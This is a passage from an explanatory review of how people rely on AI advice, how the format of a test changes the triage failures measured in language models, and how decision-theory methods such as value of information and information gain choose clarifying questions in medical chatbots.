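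A judge can be influenced by a model's answer without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone asked to verify whether a powerful model is safe can guess how the model would answer, and may already be inclined to believe that answer because the model is usually right. They recommend testing oversight methods on judges who begin with this bias.

### Whether expertise protects

Experts can check a bad answer against their own knowledge. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how far this protects them. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then with CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answer. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the answer before making their final choice.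 The physicians' invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. Like the laypeople in the other experiments, the physicians improved a great deal but remained less accurate than the system advising them.

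When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Physicians therefore missed 61 correct answers by relying on CORA too little and lost only 17 by relying on it too much. The 17 errors are arguably worse, because the patient would have been better off if the physician had never consulted CORA.

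When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed supportive. A passage may be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would establish the answer.

Trusting the citations was usually sensible. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But people who trust the citations have little defence against a wrong answer that has a supporting one.

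The study does not prove that the citations caused physicians to give in. The researchers did not control which answers had convincing citations, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted their own choice may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The figures on resistance come from only 48 decisions. No comparison group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may have come from considering the questions a second time.

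Expertise partly protected these physicians from CORA's errors. When CORA was wrong, they were right on their own about half the time, and they kept most of those correct answers. Laypeople have fewer correct answers to keep and are less able to tell whether a passage proves a claim or merely mentions the same disease. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

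People with some training can gain more than these results might suggest. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. When people are so unlikely to find the answer alone, they can still benefit greatly from a model even if they rely on it too little to get its full benefit.

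### When a person's judgement improves the result

Researchers had documented this pattern before chatbots became common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them using older kinds of AI such as image classifiers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

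The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46. The review illustrates this with two tasks from one study that shared an interface and had equally accurate AI. The table lists them alongside the experiments described above.

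| Task | People alone (%) | People with AI (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 69 | 73 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 90 | 73 |
| Choosing a level of care with Ada (Kopka and colleagues) | 53 | 65 | 70 |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55 | 71 | 75 |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71 | 83 | 88 |

In the four tasks where the AI was stronger, people gained between two-thirds and four-fifths of what they would have gained by accepting every answer. Only the bird-watchers outperformed their AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, laypeople are less likely to notice a model's errors, because they consult it when they know less than it does. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose biology novices gained a great deal from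 models but often scored below them.

Showing people more about the AI's reasoning has had mixed results as a remedy. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations, but those experiments differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not be the cause. The dermatologists' experience with citations suggests that supporting material can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

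Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave each a different part of the task had better results, whether the combination was compared with people working alone or with the better of the two. This is also only a correlation, and the earlier review found only three experiments of this kind.

Another possibility is to combine independent judgements by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups of people and models together were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone. The people and models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. A patient at home has no panel of doctors whose judgements can be combined with the model's, but can give the model information about their body and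 circumstances that it has no other way of getting.

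## How the format of a test changes the failure it reports

Some failures that researchers attribute to models may come from the tests, which limit what a model can say and how a marker can score it. In the best-documented dispute, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. When another team put the same emergencies to six other models, the rate ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the format of the question and answer.

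### Where the 51.6% comes from

The figure is 33 of 64 responses. The 64 came from four vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, and whether the message included someone else's opinion or an obstacle to getting care. Two vignettes describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, the emergency that threatened the patient who skipped insulin. In each pair, one vignette includes measurements such as blood results, and the other gives only symptoms and history.

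| Vignette | Responses advising less than emergency care |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. All 33 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one level below emergency care.

The 16 versions of each vignette are nearly identical, so the 64 responses provide much less evidence than responses to 64 separate emergencies would. After a journal reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 33 in 192, or 17%, which shows how much the rate depends on the choice of cases. The pooled rate isn't a fairer estimate, though,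 because the team chose the new cases as textbook emergencies and tested them more than two weeks later.

Press coverage sometimes misreported the result. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* gave the under-triage rate as 48%, which is the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health triaged correctly.

The prompt required the model to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. The letter A meant monitoring at home, B meant seeing a doctor within weeks, C meant seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D meant going to the emergency department now. The model had to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. According to DHInsights, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company designed the tool for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up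 questions.

This objection can explain the 51.6% only if changing the test's format removes errors, rather than replacing them with others, and does so for ChatGPT Health on these emergencies.

### When a letter hides the right advice

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. The first used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction. Five models received patient-style messages with and without exam-style instructions like those in the original study. Two language models acted as judges and converted the free-text replies into answer letters. Accuracy was 70.1% without the exam instructions and 63.6% with them.

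The largest effect came from one asthma case. The team changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times per model. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of its runs, GPT-5.2 in four and Gemini 3 Flash in six. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In a smaller test, adding the ban on clarifying questions made almost no difference.

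Requiring a model to answer with only a letter can therefore make it seem not to recognise an emergency, even when it would send the patient to hospital if it could answer in its own words. ChatBench had similarly found that letter-only scores were usually lower than free-text scores.

### The original vignettes in four formats

For the second experiment, the team gave six models the 60 original vignettes in their basic version, with no added opinion or obstacle to care. The team rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

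| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes (%) | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |

This time, patient-style messages produced both the lowest score, with free-text answers, and the highest, when the answer had to be a letter. Removing the exam instructions from the original wording did not significantly change overall accuracy, but under-triage of the emergencies doubled.

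The effect varied between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9 points lower with patient-style wording and free text than with the original prompt, while GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models hardly changed. In a single further run, the team preceded the patient-style messages with an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, up from 74.2% in plain free text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. This reversed the two models' ranking, so a tester who tried only one of these prompts could have ranked either model higher.

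### Why the two experiments disagree

Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer defend their earlier conclusion that natural interaction fixes triage failures. They attribute the reversal partly to the first experiment's sparser, machine-written cases and partly to its design, which removed some background instructions along with the requirement to answer with a letter. They put most weight on how free text is scored, because a judge has to reduce a detailed reply to one of four levels.

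Scoring alone can't explain the reversal, because both experiments compared letters that models chose with prose that judges converted. The patient-style wording can't either, since the first experiment used the same messages with and without the exam instructions. The closest comparison in the second experiment is between the two patient-style rows of the table, where free text scored 5.7 points lower.

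The cases are a more likely explanation. The first experiment's ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and had fruity-smelling breath, a classic sign. The original patient was thirsty and mildly nauseated but could keep water down. When a case is plainly an emergency, models tend to say so in prose, and a judge can easily score the reply. In early or borderline cases, models give more qualified advice, which is harder to fit to the scale.

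### How conditional advice becomes an error

The four-level scale has no level for being seen the same day. On the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (the acids behind the condition) immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, so they often recorded C. The answer key accepts only D for this vignette, so a C counts as under-triage. For 24 of the other vignettes, the key accepts either C or D, and the same advice would count as correct.

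The advice is really a rule that depends on x, what the patient finds on checking:

advice(x) = D if the readings are high or unavailable; same-day care otherwise

A patient with ketoacidosis should either find high readings or be unable to check, and both lead to D. The judges scored the advice meant for a patient who turns out not to have ketoacidosis. The advice can still fail if the patient stops reading early or misreads the meter, but that failure would happen after the model answers, and this experiment had no patients reading the answer.

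This defence works less well for asthma. On the symptoms-only vignette, the models' answers recommended care within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, so a patient could follow the advice without going to the emergency department. Across the four emergency vignettes, the judges assigned 96 labels to patient-style free-text answers. Of these, 48 were below D, all of them C, with 33 for asthma and 15 for ketoacidosis. Counting the 15 ketoacidosis labels as correct would lower the under-triage rate from 50% to 34%.

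Conditional advice was common throughout the experiment. About 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages recommended more urgent care if certain facts, which the model did not know, were true, and 37% asked at least one question. These figures are estimates from keyword searches, but they suggest that the test often scored a model's first reply as though it were its final advice.

### The clinician's audit

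The doctor who had checked the rewrites also labelled a sample of 24 replies without seeing the judges' labels. The team had deliberately included many hard ones. Of the 23 replies in the main comparison, the doctor's label matched at least one judge's on 14 and both judges' on four.

For 15 contested replies, the team then asked the doctor separately what the model had recommended and what it should have recommended. The doctor agreed with at least one judge every time about what the model had recommended, but the doctor's own choice of care fell within the answer key's accepted range for only six of the 15. The doctor rated 20 of the 23 replies as safe.

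These results weaken the claim that the judges misread the models' replies, and suggest that much of the dispute is about the answer key. The sample included two replies to the symptoms-only emergencies, and the doctor thought both recommended C and that C was appropriate.

Three physicians on Ramaswamy's team judged these emergencies differently. They assigned levels independently, using published guidelines, and agreed almost perfectly. They also point out that ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, even when mild. The opinion of one doctor, who also co-wrote the critique, on a small sample isn't enough to overturn their judgement. The doctor's doubts are stronger for the symptoms-only asthma vignette, which keeps the D label but omits the blood gas and lung measurements that pointed to approaching respiratory failure.

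### Whether the format explains the original rate

Converting prose into letters cannot have caused the original 51.6%, because ChatGPT Health chose its own letters. Forcing it to choose a letter could have caused the result if it had recommended emergency care in its explanations and then chosen C, but the explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues published are consistent with C. In one ketoacidosis case with full blood results, ChatGPT Health identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis, and in another it recommended getting medical assessment "soon". These are selected excerpts, and the prompt may have shaped the explanations too, but they show no sign that ChatGPT Health gave correct advice and then chose the wrong letter.

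With the original prompt, the six models in the replication under-triaged emergencies only 16.7% of the time, and every error was on the symptoms-only asthma vignette. The prompt therefore does not make every model fail at the 51.6% rate reported for ChatGPT Health. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because the replication used only the basic version of each vignette. On those four versions, ChatGPT Health made one error (25%).

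In a separate check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions without an added opinion, but in only one of the eight that included an opinion, so running every version might have raised the replication's rate. The team also could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

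Ramaswamy's team does not appear to have replied publicly to the replication, but they had already discussed its main objection during peer review. A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and then assigning its replies to the four levels. The team answered that they had not tested other prompts, and that fixed categories made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation. The replication gives some support to the point about interpretation, since its two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text replies to patient-style messages. Ramaswamy's team also acknowledged that a forced choice could miss hedged advice, and added this to the paper's limitations.

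They also argued that the reported error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete information. That is plausible, but real patients can also answer questions. Extra information also didn't clearly help ChatGPT Health with emergencies. It under-triaged 56.2% of emergencies with measurements and 46.9% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. But across all the vignettes with a single correct triage level, measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%.

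### The same shift in larger tests

Four vignettes are too few to establish a general pattern. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared letter answers with ordinary replies on the same four-level scale, using 527 cases that each had a single agreed level of urgency. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was almost the same, at 70.6% with letters and 71.5% with ordinary replies. But with ordinary replies, under-triage rose from 11.5% to 23.8% and over-triage fell from 17.9% to 4.7%. Every model under-triaged more often in ordinary replies. A judge again had to assign each reply to one of the four levels, so the advice may have been less urgent or may only have been scored that way.

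The effect on accuracy varies between models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on the 60 vignettes in patient-style wording. Answering in free text instead of by letter raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10 for the larger Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, the smaller model's letter accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score, so much of its apparent failure came from the layout of the options.

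A simple classifier could identify possible emergencies from a model's internal activity as it read each case, and did so about equally well in both formats. This suggests that the difference between formats arises when the model produces its answer, although information present inside a model does not necessarily affect what it writes. Adding a fifth label for deferred decisions explained little of the difference in accuracy, and the judges agreed on that label for at most four of any model's 60 replies.

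Other tests make more room for qualified answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, accepts some near matches, and separately records replies with no clear recommendation. Accepting near matches raised ChatGPT-5.5's score from 77.3% to 88.7%. But the more generous scoring did not eliminate under-triage, which the study counted in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5 and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

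Even when a test lets models request more information, how well they notice that it is missing can depend on how they are asked. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on partial case histories, letting them choose one of three levels of care or request more information. According to the answer key, they should have requested more information at 37 points, but the models did so at between 0 and 10 of them. When one model, Jev, was asked a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information to recommend care, it identified 36 of the 37 points, compared with 3 before. However, it also answered no at 54 of the 98 points where, according to the key, it had enough.

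### Patient-style wording with every fact included

The rewritten messages in the second experiment sound like a patient but contain everything in the vignette. In the ketoacidosis case with measurements, the patient mentions diabetes in the first sentence and later reports a blood pH of 7.31. Even the symptoms-only messages include every symptom and piece of history that the vignette's author considered relevant.

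The 84.4% score is a form of model-alone accuracy, because a tester supplied the facts. It suggests that patient-style wording need not reduce accuracy when the facts are complete. It does not measure how well the models would do with someone like the vomiting patient described by Hua and colleagues, who at first did not mention having diabetes.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test over several messages, with the patient's answers scripted, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. For a good question to make a difference, the script would have to withhold some facts until the model asked for them.

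## When a question is worth asking

A model that can ask questions still has to choose which ones to ask. Asking the vomiting patient about every illness and every medicine would eventually uncover the skipped insulin, but the patient might fall asleep before then. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, a question is worth asking if the answer is expected to improve the decision by enough to outweigh the delay and effort of asking.

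### The value of information

Let L(a, s) be the loss from taking action a when the true situation is s, and let P(s) be the probability the model gives to that situation. Let y be a possible answer to question q, and c(q) the cost of asking it, in the same units as the loss. The value of information is

V(q) = minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σᵧ P(y | q) minₐ Σₛ P(s | y) L(a, s) − c(q)

The first term is the expected loss of the best action now. The second is the expected loss after hearing the answer, found by taking the loss of the best action for each possible answer and averaging these losses by how likely each answer is. If no question has a positive value, the model should stop asking and give its advice. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). They use gains instead of losses and subtract the cost separately.

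Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of people who send the vomiting patient's first message have a diabetic emergency. Staying home with the emergency has a loss of 100, a needless hospital trip has a loss of 4, and the two correct decisions have no loss. Without a follow-up question, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for staying home and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 for going to hospital, so hospital is the better advice.

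Now suppose that "Do you take insulin?" gets a yes from 90% of the emergencies and 2% of the other patients. After a yes, the chance of an emergency is about 70%, and the patient should go to hospital. After a no, it is about 0.5%, and the patient should stay home. Some mistakes remain, because 1.9% of all patients go to hospital needlessly and 0.5% stay home with an emergency. The expected loss is

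0.019 × 4 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.576

The question is therefore worth 3.8 − 0.576 = 3.224 before subtracting the burden of asking it. Even an answer that revealed the cause with certainty could be worth at most 3.8.

All of this benefit comes from the patients who answer no, since those who answer yes would have gone to hospital anyway. The question spares 93% of patients a needless trip but misses one emergency in ten. If a model would otherwise have told everyone to stay home, as the models tested by Hua and colleagues did in their first replies, the same question catches nine emergencies in ten and lowers the expected loss from 5 to 0.576.

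The hospital is the better choice when 100p is greater than 4(1 − p), where p is the probability of an emergency. This is true when p is above about 3.8%. An answer can improve the decision only if it moves p across this threshold.

### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, which they measure with entropy. If S is the unknown situation, its entropy in bits is

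H(S) = −Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s)

Entropy is zero when one situation is certain, and it is highest when all are equally likely. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from learning the answer:

IG(q) = H(S) − Σᵧ P(y | q) H(S | y)

Here H(S | y) is the entropy that remains after answer y.

Suppose that, of the 95% of vomiting patients without an emergency, half have food poisoning and half have a stomach virus. The entropy of the cause is then 1.24 bits. The table compares the insulin question with two others, again using invented figures. Everyone with food poisoning says yes to the question about the meal, everyone with a virus says no, and patients with the emergency are equally likely to say either.

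| Question | Yes from emergencies (%) | Yes from other patients (%) | Information gain (bits) | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you take insulin? | 90 | 2 | 0.19 | 3.224 |
| Did anyone who shared your last meal get sick? | 50 | 50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Does your breath smell fruity? | 20 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |

The question about the meal yields five times as much information as the insulin question but does not help with this decision. The answer nearly settles which harmless illness the patient has, but any answer leaves the chance of an emergency at 5%, so the advice stays the same.

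The question about breath is worthless for a different reason. A yes raises the chance of an emergency to 91%, but a no lowers it only to 4.0%, which is still above the line, so the patient should go to hospital either way. The same question might be well worth asking if the choices included calling an ambulance, because a question's value depends on the actions available.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a related rule for assistants that act on a person's behalf. An answer has positive value only if it changes the assistant's beliefs, what the person has authorised, or the value of later actions. So asking "Shall I go ahead and pay?" can be useful even when the assistant is sure of the reply, because the assistant needs permission to pay.

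Information gain has the practical advantage of requiring no list of actions and no estimate of how bad each mistake would be. The information may also help with a later, unspecified decision. For example, once the emergency is ruled out, the patient may want to know whether to warn the other people at the meal. If all mistakes are about equally bad, the two measures will often favour similar questions.

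A value-of-information rule and a confidence threshold can stop at different points when the stakes vary, as Dong and colleagues showed with guessing games. A model had to identify an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's illness, for a reward of 10, with 0.05 deducted for each question. In one animal game, a model using the value of information stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca. A model told to continue until it was 90% confident needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In one medical case, the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information rule continued to a thirteenth and got it right. These are two selected examples, but they illustrate that a confidence threshold ignores the stakes.

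### Ranking questions from a help forum

The formulas need probabilities and losses that nobody gives a chatbot. An early approach was to learn them from people who ask clarifying questions for their own purposes. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) collected 77,097 cases from StackExchange, a group of websites where volunteers help with problems people post. In each case, someone posted a computing problem, another user asked a question about it, and the first person supplied the missing detail.

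One person wanted help configuring settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. A useful question would be which version they had. The make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter, so asking about it would not be useful. Asking whether they had one exact version on one exact type of processor would probably get a "no" that helped very little.

Rao and Daumé scored each candidate question with a formula they call the expected value of perfect information:

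EVPI(q | p) = Σₐ P(a | p, q) U(p + a)

Here p is the post, a is a possible answer, and U(p + a) is the usefulness of the post with that answer added. The formula does not subtract the usefulness of the original post. Subtracting it would lower every question's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, but without that subtraction a system cannot use the score to decide whether to ask anything at all.

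For each post, a search program found the ten most similar posts in the collection, including the post itself. The questions people had asked about those ten posts were the candidates, and the replies were the possible answers. A neural network estimated P and U. The researchers trained U to be high for the question and answer that belonged to the post and low for the other nine. U therefore measures resemblance to what volunteers asked, which is only a stand-in for a better solution.

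Ten experts, working in pairs, judged 500 posts. In 27.7% of cases, at least one of the two experts had called the method's top-ranked question the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that did not use the formula and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed the question that someone had actually asked about the post, the differences between the networks were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the formula itself helped is weak.

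The experts seldom agreed on the best question, but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other. About 85% of posts had more than two questions that both experts considered valid. So a system may not need to find the best question if it can avoid useless ones.

### Getting the probabilities from a language model

Rao and Daumé had to train their network on thousands of examples. Later methods instead get the probabilities by prompting an existing language model. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of possibilities, such as the diseases a patient might have. The model proposes several yes-or-no questions and, for each one, sorts the possibilities by whether they would give a yes or a no. It then simulates the follow-up questions after each answer, up to three steps ahead, because a question that reveals little by itself may lead to a better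 one.

Each question in this tree gets a score based on its information gain. If p is the combined probability of the possibilities that would give a yes, the gain is

IG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The method reduces the score further when the split is uneven. It adds up the scores along each imagined path, averages over the answers and follow-up questions, and asks the question with the highest expected total.

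In their experiments, Hu and colleagues treated all possibilities as equally likely. Suppose the vomiting patient has eight possible illnesses, and only one of them would mean a yes to the insulin question. That question gains 0.54 bits, while one that splits the eight into two groups of four gains a full bit. The method would rank the even split higher, even if that split put the emergency in a group with three harmless illnesses.

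Across five models and five sets of problems, the method raised success rates by an average of 38.1% compared with just prompting the model to ask questions. The table gives GPT-4's success rates on three of the sets, with GPT-4 also playing the person who answered. In half the tests the model received the full list of possible diseases or faults, and in the other half it had to think of them itself.

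| Problem | Ordinary prompting, no list (%) | With the method, no list (%) | Ordinary prompting, list given (%) | With the method, list given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 44.2 | 49.1 | 91.3 | 97.0 |
| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 45.7 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 88.0 |
| Technical faults, 153 types | 38.4 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 67.3 |

The list of five diseases mattered far more than the choice of questions. A chatbot for the public has no such list, so the figures in the second and third columns are more relevant.

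*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) drops the assumptions that all possibilities are equally likely and that every answer eliminates some of them. In its system, a language model makes rough judgements in words and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The paper's example is a patient who complains of headaches and asks what the cause could be.

1. The language model lists unknown facts that would narrow down the answer, with a few possible values for each. One is whether blood vessels are involved, and another is whether the headaches are episodic, chronic or acute.
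2. It labels each value likely, neutral or unlikely. The program turns these labels into weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and scales them to add up to 1. If "vascular" is neutral and "non-vascular" is likely, their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62.
3. The model writes questions in everyday language, lists a few possible answers to each, and labels how likely each answer would be for each value.
4. The program calculates the information gain of every question it has not yet used and asks the one with the highest.
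5. The patient replies freely. The model judges how well the reply matches each of the listed answers, and the program updates the probabilities.
6. If the remaining questions seem unable to reduce the uncertainty enough before the limit, the model adds another unknown fact and writes questions about it.
7. When one diagnosis becomes probable enough, or the questions run out, the model reads the conversation and the most probable combination of values and gives its answer.

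The update in the fifth step is a form of Bayes' rule:

P′(θ) ∝ P(θ) Σᵧ ωᵧ K(y | θ)

Here, θ is one combination of values, such as vascular and episodic, and P and P′ are its probabilities before and after the reply. K(y | θ) is the probability of the listed answer y if θ is true, and ωᵧ is how well the patient's reply matches that answer. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. In the headache example, the reply matches "yes, definitely" with a weight of 0.91, and the probability of a vascular, episodic headache rises from 19% to 59%.

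Using Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, the system chose the right diagnosis in 73.6% of 140 medical cases when it could ask a simulated patient up to 25 questions. The same model scored 83.6% when it received all the facts at once, and about 56% with the best of the other questioning methods. The 73.6% is inflated because it comes from the best of several settings tried on the same cases. When the researchers chose the settings on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, the system still beat the strongest alternative in four of six comparisons across three kinds of problem and two models.

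A separate test, with a limit of ten questions, measured which parts of the system mattered. Accuracy was 67.9% when the program chose questions by information gain, 61.4% when the language model chose from the same questions, and 52.1% when the choice was random. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so choosing by information gain was clearly better than choosing at random, but its advantage over the model's choice is uncertain.

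These tests scored every wrong diagnosis equally, so they cannot show whether a system that maximises information gain would overlook an unlikely but dangerous cause.

### Fixed lists and flowcharts

A simpler solution is to have experts choose the questions in advance. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot around 100 charts from a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011. Each chart is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice such as seeing a doctor. One component uses the patient's age, sex and first message to pick a chart. A second decides whether each reply means yes or no, and a third words the questions and advice.

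In a chart of this kind, physicians have decided beforehand which questions are worth asking. If the chart for vomiting has a question about diabetes, everyone who reaches that point gets the question, even when the model would never have asked it otherwise. A clinician can also read, check and change the chart, which is much harder to do with probabilities that a language model produces during a conversation.

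The system picked the right chart for 84.66% of 2,000 first messages written by language models. A simpler similarity search put the right chart in its top three 95.29% of the time, and the researchers suggest showing patients those three. The system handled 99.10% of 37,200 machine-written replies acceptably, which included staying at the same question when a reply was unclear.

Small errors add up over a conversation. If a patient answers eight questions and the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong turns is 0.991⁸, or about 93%. Multiplying by the chance of starting on the right chart lowers this to about 79%. The system can't detect or recover from a wrong chart, and a first message about food poisoning could easily lead to one.

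A fixed chart also cannot ask a crucial question earlier for a patient who seems likely to need it. Liu and colleagues suggest weighting each question so that the system can ask the most valuable ones first, which would make charts more like the methods above.

Choosing questions one at a time has its own weakness, because the most informative next question may not belong to the best set. Echarghaoui and colleagues prove that their rule gathers, on average, at least 63% of the information that the best fixed set of the same size would. The proof assumes that the probabilities are right and that the answers to different questions are independent once the true situation is known. A very well designed list could therefore beat the adaptive rule, but such a list would be hard to find for every first message.

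### When the probabilities are wrong

In the invented example, the insulin question is worth asking only if the model's initial probability of an emergency is between about 0.09% and 28%. Outside that range, the answer wouldn't change the advice, which is to go to hospital if the probability is higher and to stay home if it is lower. Suppose the patient's talk of food poisoning leads the model to put the chance at one in 2,000, when it is really one in 20. The model will calculate that the question is worthless and recommend staying home, and the true expected loss of that advice is 5.

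An emergency missing from the model's set of possibilities effectively has a probability of zero, so no question about it can have any value. It therefore matters that a system can add possibilities during the conversation. When Echarghaoui and colleagues turned that step off, accuracy in the ten-question test fell from 67.9% to 58.6%.

They also varied the weights assigned to the labels. Changing them from 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 52.1%, while the flatter weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 lowered it only to 70.7%. Starting with too much confidence therefore reduced accuracy far more than starting with too little. The labels are also unreliable. When a second model, GPT-5-nano, labelled the same initial possibilities, it agreed with the first on only 55.5% of them.

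On the medical cases, the system's probabilities were too confident with all five models the researchers tested, which would tend to make it stop asking questions too soon. Dong and colleagues also found that their models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. Both methods can improve results even when the probabilities are imperfect, but they are least reliable in medicine, where a missed question does the most harm.

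### When the answers are unreliable

The vomiting patient, who spoke of a "sugar problem" and a "shot", might answer no to a question about insulin. Suppose that only 20% of people with the emergency say yes, but the model still believes that 90% do. It will send home everyone who says no, and the expected loss becomes

0.019 × 4 + 0.040 × 100 = 4.076

This is worse than the 3.8 from sending everyone to hospital without asking. If the model accounted for how unreliable the answer was, it would recommend hospital even after a "no", and the question would be useless but harmless. Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question never has negative value under the model's own probabilities, but it can do harm if those probabilities are wrong.

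Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method rules out possibilities too firmly, since someone without a fever can still have COVID-19. BALAR can match a reply to several listed answers, which reduces the effect of vague language but offers little protection against a clear but false answer. The flowchart system asks again when a reply is vague, and it treated about three-quarters of the deliberately vague replies as uncertain. Asking again is safer than guessing, but it makes the conversation longer.

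### When people tire of answering

A question takes time to answer and effort to understand, and people may be reluctant to reveal something private. Dong and colleagues treat this burden as the same for every question, which they admit is a simplification, because the tenth question probably annoys people more than the first.

Their method asked far fewer questions in some tasks. When a model had to predict which of three flights a person would prefer, it asked an average of 1.5 questions and scored as well as a model that always asked four. But in a set of games where each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the highest they tried, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. A system with accurate probabilities would have asked no questions, so the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help.

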